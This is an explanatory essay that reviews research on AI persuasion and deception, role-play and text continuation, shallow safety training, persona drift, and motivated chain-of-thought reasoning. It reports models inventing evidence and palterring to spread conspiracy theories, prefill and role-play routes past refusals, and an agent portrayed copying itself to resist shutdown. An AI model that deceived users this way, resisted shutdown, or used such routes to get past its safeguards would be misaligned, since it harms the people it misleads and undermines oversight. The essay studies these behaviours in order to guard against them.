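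A model that declined could still be good at misleading. When GPT-5.6 Sol did write what it was told to, GPT-4.1-mini gave the false answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the typical model did the writing. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a low score on such a test can reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Someone who got around that unwillingness would have a very effective persuader. The test covers simple questions of fact, though, so it does not show whether these models would also decline to argue against human control.

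### Conspiracy theories and real people

Models' willingness to argue a false or harmful case matters more because they are persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, coached experts could match it.

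*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines whether information has to be true to persuade people. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued either for the theory or against it, and asked for a new rating afterwards. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

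The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. The instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes was small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment repeated this with ordinary GPT-4o and 814 people, and the safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-4o tried to persuade people in 97 percent of conversations when told to argue for the theory and 99 percent when told to argue against it. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points in the first group and fell by 12.9 in the second. Unlike Anthropic's Paired Prompts, this experiment compared sound conclusions with unsound ones, and GPT-4o argued for both almost equally often.

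Participants had little to warn them that they were being misled. In both experiments, people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer than people who heard the case against it did. They also found the AI more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because the participants already half believed the theory, so a model that argued against it had to contradict them.

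The true case's one advantage was that it more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Many people became somewhat more inclined to believe the theory after hearing the false case, and a smaller number more or less gave it up after hearing the true one.

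These results are limited because the participants were undecided. This makes the comparison fair, since undecided people have about as much room to move in either direction. But they are probably easier to persuade than people with firm views, and the experiments do not show whether a model could convert a sceptic.

### Telling the model to use only true claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. The case for it raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9.

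The instruction seems to have worked in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o had to argue for the theory, it did not really do so. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest it argued for the theory but had less effect. If *b* is the average rise in those other conversations, then

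0.852 × *b* + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.55,

which makes *b* about 7.8 points. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about four points of the seven-point reduction, and the conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory account for the other three. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to those conversations, which seems to undervalue the effect of the instruction on the arguments themselves.

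The researchers also checked the model's claims with a separate AI system that could search the web, counting a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, 22.8 percent of its claims were false. The instruction reduced this to 5.9 percent. GPT-4o could therefore already tell true claims from false ones fairly well, but had not used that ability to decide what to argue.

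This result is encouraging for such a simple measure, but Costello and colleagues describe it as exploratory because they did not register the third experiment in advance. The instruction would help a developer who wants an honest product, but someone who writes a model's instructions in order to deceive could leave it out.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. To support a theory about a government plot, for example, a model could accurately describe an old programme that officials did conceal, without mentioning the lack of evidence for the alleged plot.

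GPT-4o also paltered outside the third experiment. Even when it was allowed to invent evidence, about three-quarters of its claims for the theories were not false by the researchers' measure. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average of 11.9. This suggests that the model had little need to lie, but the comparison is not conclusive, because some theories have more true facts supporting them than others and may also be easier to argue for.

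Someone who supervises a model only by checking its statements will find no errors in an argument where every claim is accurate but the selection is misleading. Readers who look up a few of the claims and find them correct may even trust the conclusion more.

### Four models, one instruction

For the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models. Each model kept its developer's normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed invented evidence. The results when the models had to argue for a theory were:

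| Model | Attempt rate | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and openly refused in 15.6 percent. People who talked to it therefore believed the theory less afterward, even though it had been instructed to make them believe it more. This shows that a leading model can resist such an instruction, and that its developer does not have to rely on prompt writers to ask for the truth.

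Each model had permission to lie, so its share of false claims doesn't show how often it says false things in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6's share was about half of Gemini 3 Pro's, but Claude raised belief at least as much, which fits the evidence on paltering.

These attempt rates also differ from those in the February retest. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had refused at similar rates when Kowal and colleagues told them to argue for conspiracy theories. Their successors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, behaved in nearly opposite ways in this experiment. The models, instructions and theories had all changed, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. An attempt rate describes how a model responds to one kind of instruction, so developers should be careful about treating it as a fixed property of the model.

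### Corrections and what people would share

The researchers could not ethically leave people with false beliefs, so everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have fabricated information, and then talked to a second AI model that rebutted the first one's false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

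Corrections can evidently undo the damage, but the conditions in these experiments were unusually favorable. The corrections arrived within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the first AI might have misled them. Someone who encounters a deceptive chatbot elsewhere is unlikely to have any of these advantages. Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

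In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the share who would publish one opposing it by 22.2. Hearing the case for the theory raised the share who would publish a supporting post by only 8 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and by about 4 with Gemini 3 Pro. None of these increases was statistically significant.

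In conversations where the model argued as instructed, arguing against the theory shifted participants' posts about three times as much as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs may spread less readily than the changes in belief imply. But the posts were imaginary, and people can act on a belief without posting about it.

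### Is this just an ordinary service?

Some people might object that these experiments treat a normal service as a danger. Speechwriters and advertisers write persuasive cases for a living, and developers deliberately train models to argue for positions on request. According to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic calls what a speaker says when playing devil's advocate "performative assertions" and exempts them from a strict rule against saying false things.

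The objection is right about the controversial statements in APE. Whether vaccination should be a personal choice is partly a question of values, and a model that argues for one answer when told to is doing what many honest users want. The attempt rate in this category can therefore be too low, but not too high. In the Inspect Evals results, o4-mini resisted conspiracy theories better than the other two models, but argued for only 61 percent of the controversial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for 96 percent of them and for only 3 percent of the crimes, so a model can decline to incite crime without refusing to argue political positions.

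The objection is much weaker when the listener does not know about the instruction, because advocates are excused partly on the grounds that their audience knows their role. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments knew that they were talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate, but they learned only afterwards that the AI might have fabricated evidence to persuade them.

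*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. Inventing evidence is clearly manipulation. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is harder to classify because a listener could check each statement and find it true. A rule against false statements would miss it, and a rule against one-sided cases would also forbid ordinary speechwriting. A better test seems to be whether listeners know they are hearing only one side.

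A more practical version of the objection is that little harm has come of any of this. Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* in November 2026 that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside research studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Akbulut and colleagues also give a reason not to read too much into attempt rates. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

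These are good reasons to treat an attempt rate as a measure of vulnerability, not of damage. They are less reassuring about incitement to serious crime, where one successful attempt in many thousands of conversations could lead to deaths and would be hard to trace to a chatbot.

The comparison with ordinary services is weakest when a model argues against human control. The debate student argues against shutdown to a judge, and no AI system is affected if she wins. In some of the APE conversations, however, the model asks the user directly for access or authority. The user can grant the request and has heard only the model's side of the argument. A model could decline to make such requests and still write the student's speech.

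## Role-play and text continuation

A model that argues an assigned case still writes as the assistant. A model can also write things that its assistant character would not endorse. In role-play, it writes what a different character would say. In text continuation, it extends an existing text, such as an unfinished article or an answer that someone else began.

In both role-play and text continuation, the model predicts what comes next, guided by a character description in the first case and by the existing text in the second. A text with no characters can therefore still lead the model to write something harmful.

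### Predicting what a character would say

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes everything a chatbot writes as role-play. In this account, the developer gives the model a hidden description of a helpful assistant, and the model writes what someone fitting that description would say. Because the description is short, the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it, and a user can draw the model into a different role, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened people and declared its love for them. Rejected lovers and rogue machines are common characters in the stories that models learn from, so a conversation that sets up one of those plots can lead the model to play the matching character.

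Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot that says it has thought of an object. A person would choose one object and stick to it, but the chatbot, unless it writes an object down somewhere, chooses none and gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. The character the model is playing is similarly unsettled early in a conversation, when many characters could have said everything so far.

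This account also distinguishes three reasons a chatbot might say something false. It may be making things up, playing a truthful character who has outdated information, or playing a deceptive one. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals made-up answers, because they vary. A deceptive character can be recognized because its lies depend on what each listener knows. For example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

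Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they thought it unclear how well their account would apply after further training.

### Portraying, adopting and acting

A model portrays a character when it writes the character's words but still applies the assistant's standards to what it will help with. It adopts the character's aims when those aims start to govern its other answers, including those outside the story. It acts as the character when it takes real actions that the character would take, such as sending an email or deleting a file. These definitions describe behaviour, so a tester can apply them without knowing whether a model has aims in any deeper sense.

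A novelist who asks a model for a speech by a machine that resists shutdown wants a portrayal, and the speech can be as persuasive as the plot needs. To check whether the model has adopted the character's aims, the novelist could leave the story and ask whether people should be able to switch AI systems off. If the model sides with the machine, and would not have done so before writing the speech, it has adopted those aims to some extent. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted to match the essay it had just written about him, which suggests that this can happen.

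A model can voice a character's opinions without endorsing them, but some of what the character says can still be harmful. If the machine's speech included working directions for disabling a real power station, a reader could follow them even though they appeared in a story.

An agent can fall into a role without being asked to play a character. For example, an operator might tell an agent to stop partway through reorganising a company's files. The agent's context now includes a long task, a capable machine and a human about to switch it off, much like the opening of a familiar story. Shanahan and colleagues point to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, and warn that a model might continue such a story the way its training text usually does. If the agent only writes a defiant sentence, it has done no more than portray the machine, but if it keeps moving files or copies itself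 to another server, the effects on the company are real even if the agent was playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about a role-playing agent that tricks a user into sending real money.

Such an agent's behavior is also hard to predict because it depends on what the character takes itself to be. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it might try to protect the hardware, the program running for all its users, the copy in a single conversation, or a saved state from which someone could restart it. A developer who blocked only one of these attempts would not prevent the others. Limits on an agent's actions therefore need to apply regardless of which character its text resembles.

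### How deep safety training goes

Continuation caused a more basic problem for early safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training mostly affected the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. They tested small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama model began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96 percent of the time.

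The researchers then had the base models, which had no safety training, continue from the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for the Llama base model and from 85 to 1 percent for the Gemma base model. Refusals are common in ordinary text, so the base models could already complete one, and safety training only had to make a model start one.

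To see how much training had changed each position in an answer, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the trained and base models' predictions at every token. If *p*(*w*) is the trained model's probability that the next token is *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the base model's, the difference is

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log( *p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*) ),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. *D* was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so a trained model that had somehow begun a harmful answer would continue much as its base model did. When the researchers placed the trained models partway into such an answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

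Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why models learn to refuse at the start of an answer but not partway through. First, when people write example refusals for training, they refuse immediately and hardly ever after they have begun to help. Second, reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model actually writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it never receives a penalty for what it would have done after a different opening.

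*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a model learns little from the rest of a refusal after its opening, because the rest is easy to predict. How much the model learns from each token depends on −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gave to the correct token. This is about 4.6 for an unexpected first token with *p* = 0.01, but about 0.01 for a later token with *p* = 0.99. The paper also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because harmful text later in an answer can have the same effect as harmful text at the start.

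Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Later work has shown that models are better able to recover from a harmful start than the 2024 results implied. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content can be detected in a model's internal activity even deep into an answer, and used that signal to restore refusals. Orgad and colleagues disabled parameters that supported harmful answers, about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of a model's total. The altered models went back to refusing even when a harmful answer had already begun, and could still explain why a request was dangerous.

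Training methods have changed too. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that the trained model differs from the base model throughout its answers to harmful requests but only slightly on ordinary ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that training works best on a few early tokens, but trains the model to use them to assess the request explicitly and decide whether to answer, instead of giving a stock refusal.

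Leading models now resist some continuations that a pure text predictor would complete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document about making a biological weapon, outside any conversation with a user, and it changed the subject every time. But that is a very severe kind of harm, and developers have worked especially hard to prevent it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes starting safety training during pretraining, still calls deep alignment an open challenge. Models that reason before answering can also fail late in their reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes research on poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of them recognised a harmful request and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, but that inclination dropped sharply just before the answer.

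### Harmful text inside a harmless task

A user can also supply a complete harmful text and ask for something innocent, such as a translation. The model then passes on words it would have refused to write itself. The code of the international association for professional translators requires them to refuse material that could harm the public interest.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues tested whether models do the same. They used a model without safeguards to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, then gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, as part of nine ordinary tasks. Some tasks, such as translating or summarising, relied mainly on the supplied text. Others required the model to add to it or write something new on the same subject.

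Translation was the worst task, with harmful output for 51 percent of the texts on average. Qwen3 gave harmful responses on an average of about four of the nine tasks per text, compared with only 0.2 for Llama 3. Telling a model to check the material for safety first reduced harmful responses substantially, which suggests that many models can detect harmful material but don't check for it when the task seems harmless.

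These figures probably overstate the danger. Courts, historians and content moderators need accurate translations of extremist writing, and someone who asks for a translation already has the text. A model does more to help a user cause harm when it extends a harmful text with its own knowledge. A low score doesn't necessarily show good judgment either, since a model that refused to translate anything would score zero. The results are better evidence that models often judge a request by its form, as GPT-4o did when it refused to help with crimes but agreed to persuade people to commit them.

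### Locating the assistant character

If the assistant is one of many characters a model can play, it matters how firmly the model stays in that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions under every version. For each role, they averaged the model's activity over the answers in which it played the role well enough. They also averaged its activity over answers given in its normal assistant manner, then subtracted the average across all roles from this assistant average.

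The result is a direction in the model's activity called the Assistant Axis. It closely matches the main way the roles differ. Evaluators and consultants are near one end, with the assistant almost at the extreme, and ghosts and bards are near the other. The same direction exists in base models, where it is associated with helpful people such as therapists and coaches. Training seems to have built the assistant largely from characters already present in the base model.

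Lu and colleagues then measured how far each model moved along this axis in conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding or writing. They moved well away when users confided emotional troubles, as in therapy, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved them. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). This suggests that the drift does little to sustain itself and that users could often reverse it. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and answered unethical requests. After a series of ordinary practical questions, it returned to its assistant manner and refused the next harmful request about half the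 time.

The researchers gave a model a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The further the model's first answer was from its usual assistant persona, the more often it complied with the request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance did not guarantee compliance, and the model complied more often when playing demons than when playing angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant. It may have treated the request as part of the role-play, so its harmful answers are only partial evidence that it had adopted a character's aims.

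To limit the movement, the researchers used a method called activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replaced the model's activity *h* with

*h* − *v* · min( ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0 ),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is a threshold near the usual position of an assistant answer. If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, nothing changes. If it is at 3, the formula moves it back to 5.

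Without capping, models told to play a harmful role gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent when the researchers asked the same questions plainly. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its summary. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in longer conversations where the uncapped models had encouraged a simulated user's delusions or isolation.

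This is promising for role-play, because the capped Qwen still played the broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. However, none of the four tests involved writing fiction. Capping might make a novelist's villain duller, since a distinctive literary voice also moves a model away from the assistant. The study also left out leading commercial models and models that reason before answering.

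Research on real coding sessions complicates the finding that coding keeps a model in character. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused copies of 57 long sessions between developers and coding agents at various points to ask unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation but name Python after hours of debugging. In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from the assistant's usual manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at the earliest point measured. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though controls suggested that other interruptions might also work.

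Ding and colleagues measured the models' descriptions of themselves, and a stated liking for Python doesn't make a model more dangerous. Their results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues if a model can lose some of the assistant's manner but keep most of its standards.

The assistant's manner can also return when a user doesn't want it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models playing sarcastic or cold characters drifted back towards their defaults over 100 turns, and the cold characters became warmer in all three. A developer might welcome this, but it would frustrate a novelist who needs a cold character to stay cold. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that telling groups of models to debate also made their assigned characters less stable.

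### Training on drunken writing

Training can change the assistant more lastingly than a conversation can. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) collected about 64,000 messages, mostly from Reddit, that appeared to come from drunk people, and trained several older models on them. They also tried simply telling the models to play a drunk person. Mackey-Laws (2026) announced the results for the University of New South Wales that September in *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*.

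On a standard set of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 21 percent when it played a drunk person and to 41 percent after training on drunken messages. For Llama 2, the figures were 31 and 51 percent. The models also became worse at keeping secrets. In one scenario, an employee wanted to reveal a colleague's cheating to earn a bonus. The ordinary model answered that this was wrong, while the drunken versions answered in favor of it.

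Shetty and colleagues conclude that the combination of careless style and loosened inhibition causes this. Abusive content and spelling mistakes don't seem to explain it on their own. About a fifth of the training messages were abusive, but removing them did not make the models safer, and training on ordinary dialogue with added spelling mistakes had much less effect.

Marks and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They argue that each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can become hostile in unrelated conversations, because a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. This doesn't happen when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns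 to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

The drunken messages came without any such frame, so a model could treat them as evidence about itself rather than about a role it had been asked to play. If so, training on the same messages should do less damage when they are presented as requested impressions of a drunk person. Shetty and colleagues did not test this, and their models, which also included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are too old to show how current ones would respond. But the experiments on insecure code suggest that developers can teach models, at least in part, the difference between portraying a behavior and adopting it.

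### If the assistant is also a role

*Attractor States* summarises the writer nostalgebraist's 2025 argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character. Developers described a helpful AI before any existed, and models filled in the gaps from their training text. On this view, banning role-play could not leave a model with only its true self, because a model that declines every other part is still playing the assistant. Its safety depends on what that character is like and how reliably the model plays it.

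The stories in the training text therefore affect safety. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. They recommend writing new AI role models, especially for traits that are rare in fiction. Being comfortable with shutdown is one of these traits, since a machine that stops when asked gives a writer little to build a plot on.

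The claim that the assistant is only a role is less certain. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from one extreme where the model is a neutral simulator and all its apparent goals belong to the characters, to another where the model has alien goals of its own and hides them behind the assistant character. Their evidence doesn't settle which view is right, but it counts against the simplest version of the simulator view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a very harmful one. In its completions, the coin selected the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the harmful one 1 percent of the time. Across many such messages, its base model favoured neither result.

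Claude was writing the user's words here, so the assistant's preferences had affected a text in which the assistant wasn't speaking. This influence may help explain why trained models resist some harmful continuations. It could also make them less faithful in role-play, if the assistant's views weaken the case a character is supposed to make.

### What role-play is for

Fiction is the most familiar use. Novelists need characters who are cruel, deluded or wrong, and a model that could write only decent people would be little help. Games need such characters too, and *Character-LLM* (2023) describes research on game characters and simulated societies, which language models have made more convincing. In teaching, a history student can question a sceptical juror from a famous trial, and a medical student can practise on a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

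Safety research also relies on role-play. Kowal and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user whom other models tried to persuade, and Lu and colleagues had models play people in distress. Without simulated users, researchers would have to run such tests on real people or skip them.

The case is perhaps strongest for rehearsing hard conversations. Someone who plans to confront a controlling father may want a model to play him, including his excuses and his temper, because a gentle, reasonable father would be useless as practice. The model has to argue, deflect and blame as he would, and say things that no assistant should say to a user in its own voice. But if the user becomes seriously upset, or asks whether the father is right, the model should stop playing him and answer as the assistant.

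## Reasoning and rationalisation

A user who rehearses a hard conversation asks the model to write a character's excuses. A model can also write excuses that nobody requested, in the chain of thought before its own answer. These are potentially more dangerous because the model then acts on them.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Motivated reasoning, or rationalisation, is reasoning steered towards a conclusion already fixed, by stressing whatever supports it and playing down the rest. Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the standard psychological account, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal use the methods that seem most likely to find the right answer, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the answer they want. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university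 may recall her past successes more readily than her failures.

In Kunda's account, people try to build a justification for a conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. This makes them feel objective. They do not notice that a different goal would have brought different memories to mind, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

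The need for a plausible justification probably restrains a language model less than it restrains a person. Most people soon run out of reasons for a bad conclusion, but developers train models to make the best case for almost any position. Some restraint remains, though. For example, when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it sometimes abandoned the case for a conspiracy theory.

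It is contested whether a model can want anything. Kunda defined motivation broadly, as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and left open how the mind represents it. For a model, we can check whether its conclusions change with what its training or instructions favour when the evidence stays the same. If they do, its reasoning is motivated in the sense that matters for safety.

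Motivated reasoning is hard to establish. Critics in the 1970s argued that people in experiments on it might have drawn flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Training could likewise change what a model treats as plausible, and its reasoning would then look motivated to anyone who did not share its assumptions.

Motivated reasoning also differs from the self-persuasion seen in debaters, who came to believe the side someone else had assigned them. A rationaliser starts with a preference and then looks for arguments to support it.

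### An accurate record of biased thinking

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports the reasoning that led to the answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that faithful reasoning can still be motivated. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop, but training has strongly disposed the agent to finish its tasks. If it considers only the reasons for continuing and writes them all down, its chain of thought is faithful but motivated. Another agent might weigh the order fairly and decide to stop, but write down an explanation unrelated to how it decided. Someone who checked only for faithfulness would catch the second agent's unfaithful explanation but miss the first agent's motivated reasoning.

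Some experiments measure a mixture of the two. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. They classed a response as motivated if the hint made the model switch to that option, and their main tests used only cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint. In some questions, the hint was that an expert had chosen the answer. Deferring to an expert is often reasonable, so in those cases the model's only fault may be that it did not admit to doing so.

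Their study is more useful as evidence about when a model settles on its conclusion. They trained probes, small programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity, to identify which responses would be motivated. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 65 and 82 percent on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models therefore often leaned towards the hinted answer before they began to justify it, though the probes made many mistakes. The most effective hint made it look as though the model had already given the answer, then asked it to explain why.

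### What a case is worth as evidence

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to be the one with the diamond. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes and works out a probability from them. Because the higher bid alone determined the arguer's conclusion, the arguments added above it cannot make it any more likely to be right.

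We should still consider the evidence a clever arguer gives. A blue stamp on box B is evidence for B whoever mentions it, but we cannot treat the arguer's list as a fair sample of the signs. Yudkowsky warned readers not to use the essay to dismiss their opponents, because even the cleverest arguer may say something true, such as that the sun is shining. *Against the Bottom Line*, a response to the essay, adds that every conclusion comes from some process, so what matters is how good that process is. Someone who decides to replace their brakes because the car's manual recommends it, and only later thinks of reasons, may well have decided correctly.

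We can state the point exactly. Suppose someone asks a model to argue for a claim and it does. The evidential weight of this fact is

*W* = P(case offered | claim true) / P(case offered | claim false).

To update on a model's willingness to argue for a claim, we multiply the odds that the claim is true by *W*, which is the probability that the model would argue for the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would if the claim were false. If *W* is 1, the model's willingness is no evidence either way. A model that supplies justification on demand has a *W* close to 1, so its willingness to make the case is little evidence that the claim is true.

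We can estimate *W* from the attempt rates that Costello and colleagues measured. GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories in 99 percent of conversations and for them in 97 percent. Nearly all of the theories were false, so its *W* is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. If we thought a claim had a 10 percent chance of being true, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.02 gives about 0.113, which is still a probability of about 10 percent.

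GPT-5.2 argued for the theories only 21.4 percent of the time. If it argues for true claims 99 percent of the time, its *W* is about 4.6, and the same claim rises from 10 to 34 percent. The table makes the same assumption for the other models:

| Model | Argues for false claims | *W* | A 10% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1.02 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1.02 | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 1.05 | 10% |
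| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 1.13 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 4.6 | 34% |

The 99 percent figure was measured for GPT-4o and assumed for the other four models. The assumption seems reasonable, since all the models that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 argued for harmless facts every time, but GPT-5.2 was not among them. The exact figure makes little difference. If GPT-5.2 argued for true claims only 90 percent of the time, *W* would be 4.2 and the probability would be 32 percent. The calculation also assumes that people ask for arguments for true and false claims in the same way, which may not hold outside an experiment.

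Even with GPT-5.2, the claim is more likely to be false than true. A model's willingness to argue for an improbable claim should rarely be enough to convince anyone, and with the other four models it should hardly count as evidence.

A reader can learn more by checking the model's claims. Costello and colleagues found that about 23 percent of GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued for the theories, and 4.5 percent when it argued against them. If a reader checks one claim at random and it is not false, the odds that the model's conclusion is right rise by a factor of 0.955 / 0.772, or about 1.24. Several such checks could add up to substantial evidence. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the shares were 5.9 and 4.0 percent and the factor fell to 1.02, so a reader would learn almost nothing from each check.

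The same reasoning applies to a model's own chain of thought. If an agent would have found a plausible case for continuing its task whether or not it should continue, finding one is no evidence that it should.

### Training a model one way and instructing it another

Howe and Carroll studied what happens when a model's instructions conflict with what it has learned to do. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, separately in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In two others, it had to recommend either a safe option or a gamble, and they rewarded caution in one and risk-taking in the other. The last two offered a choice between a reward now and a larger one later, and they trained the model towards a different choice in each.

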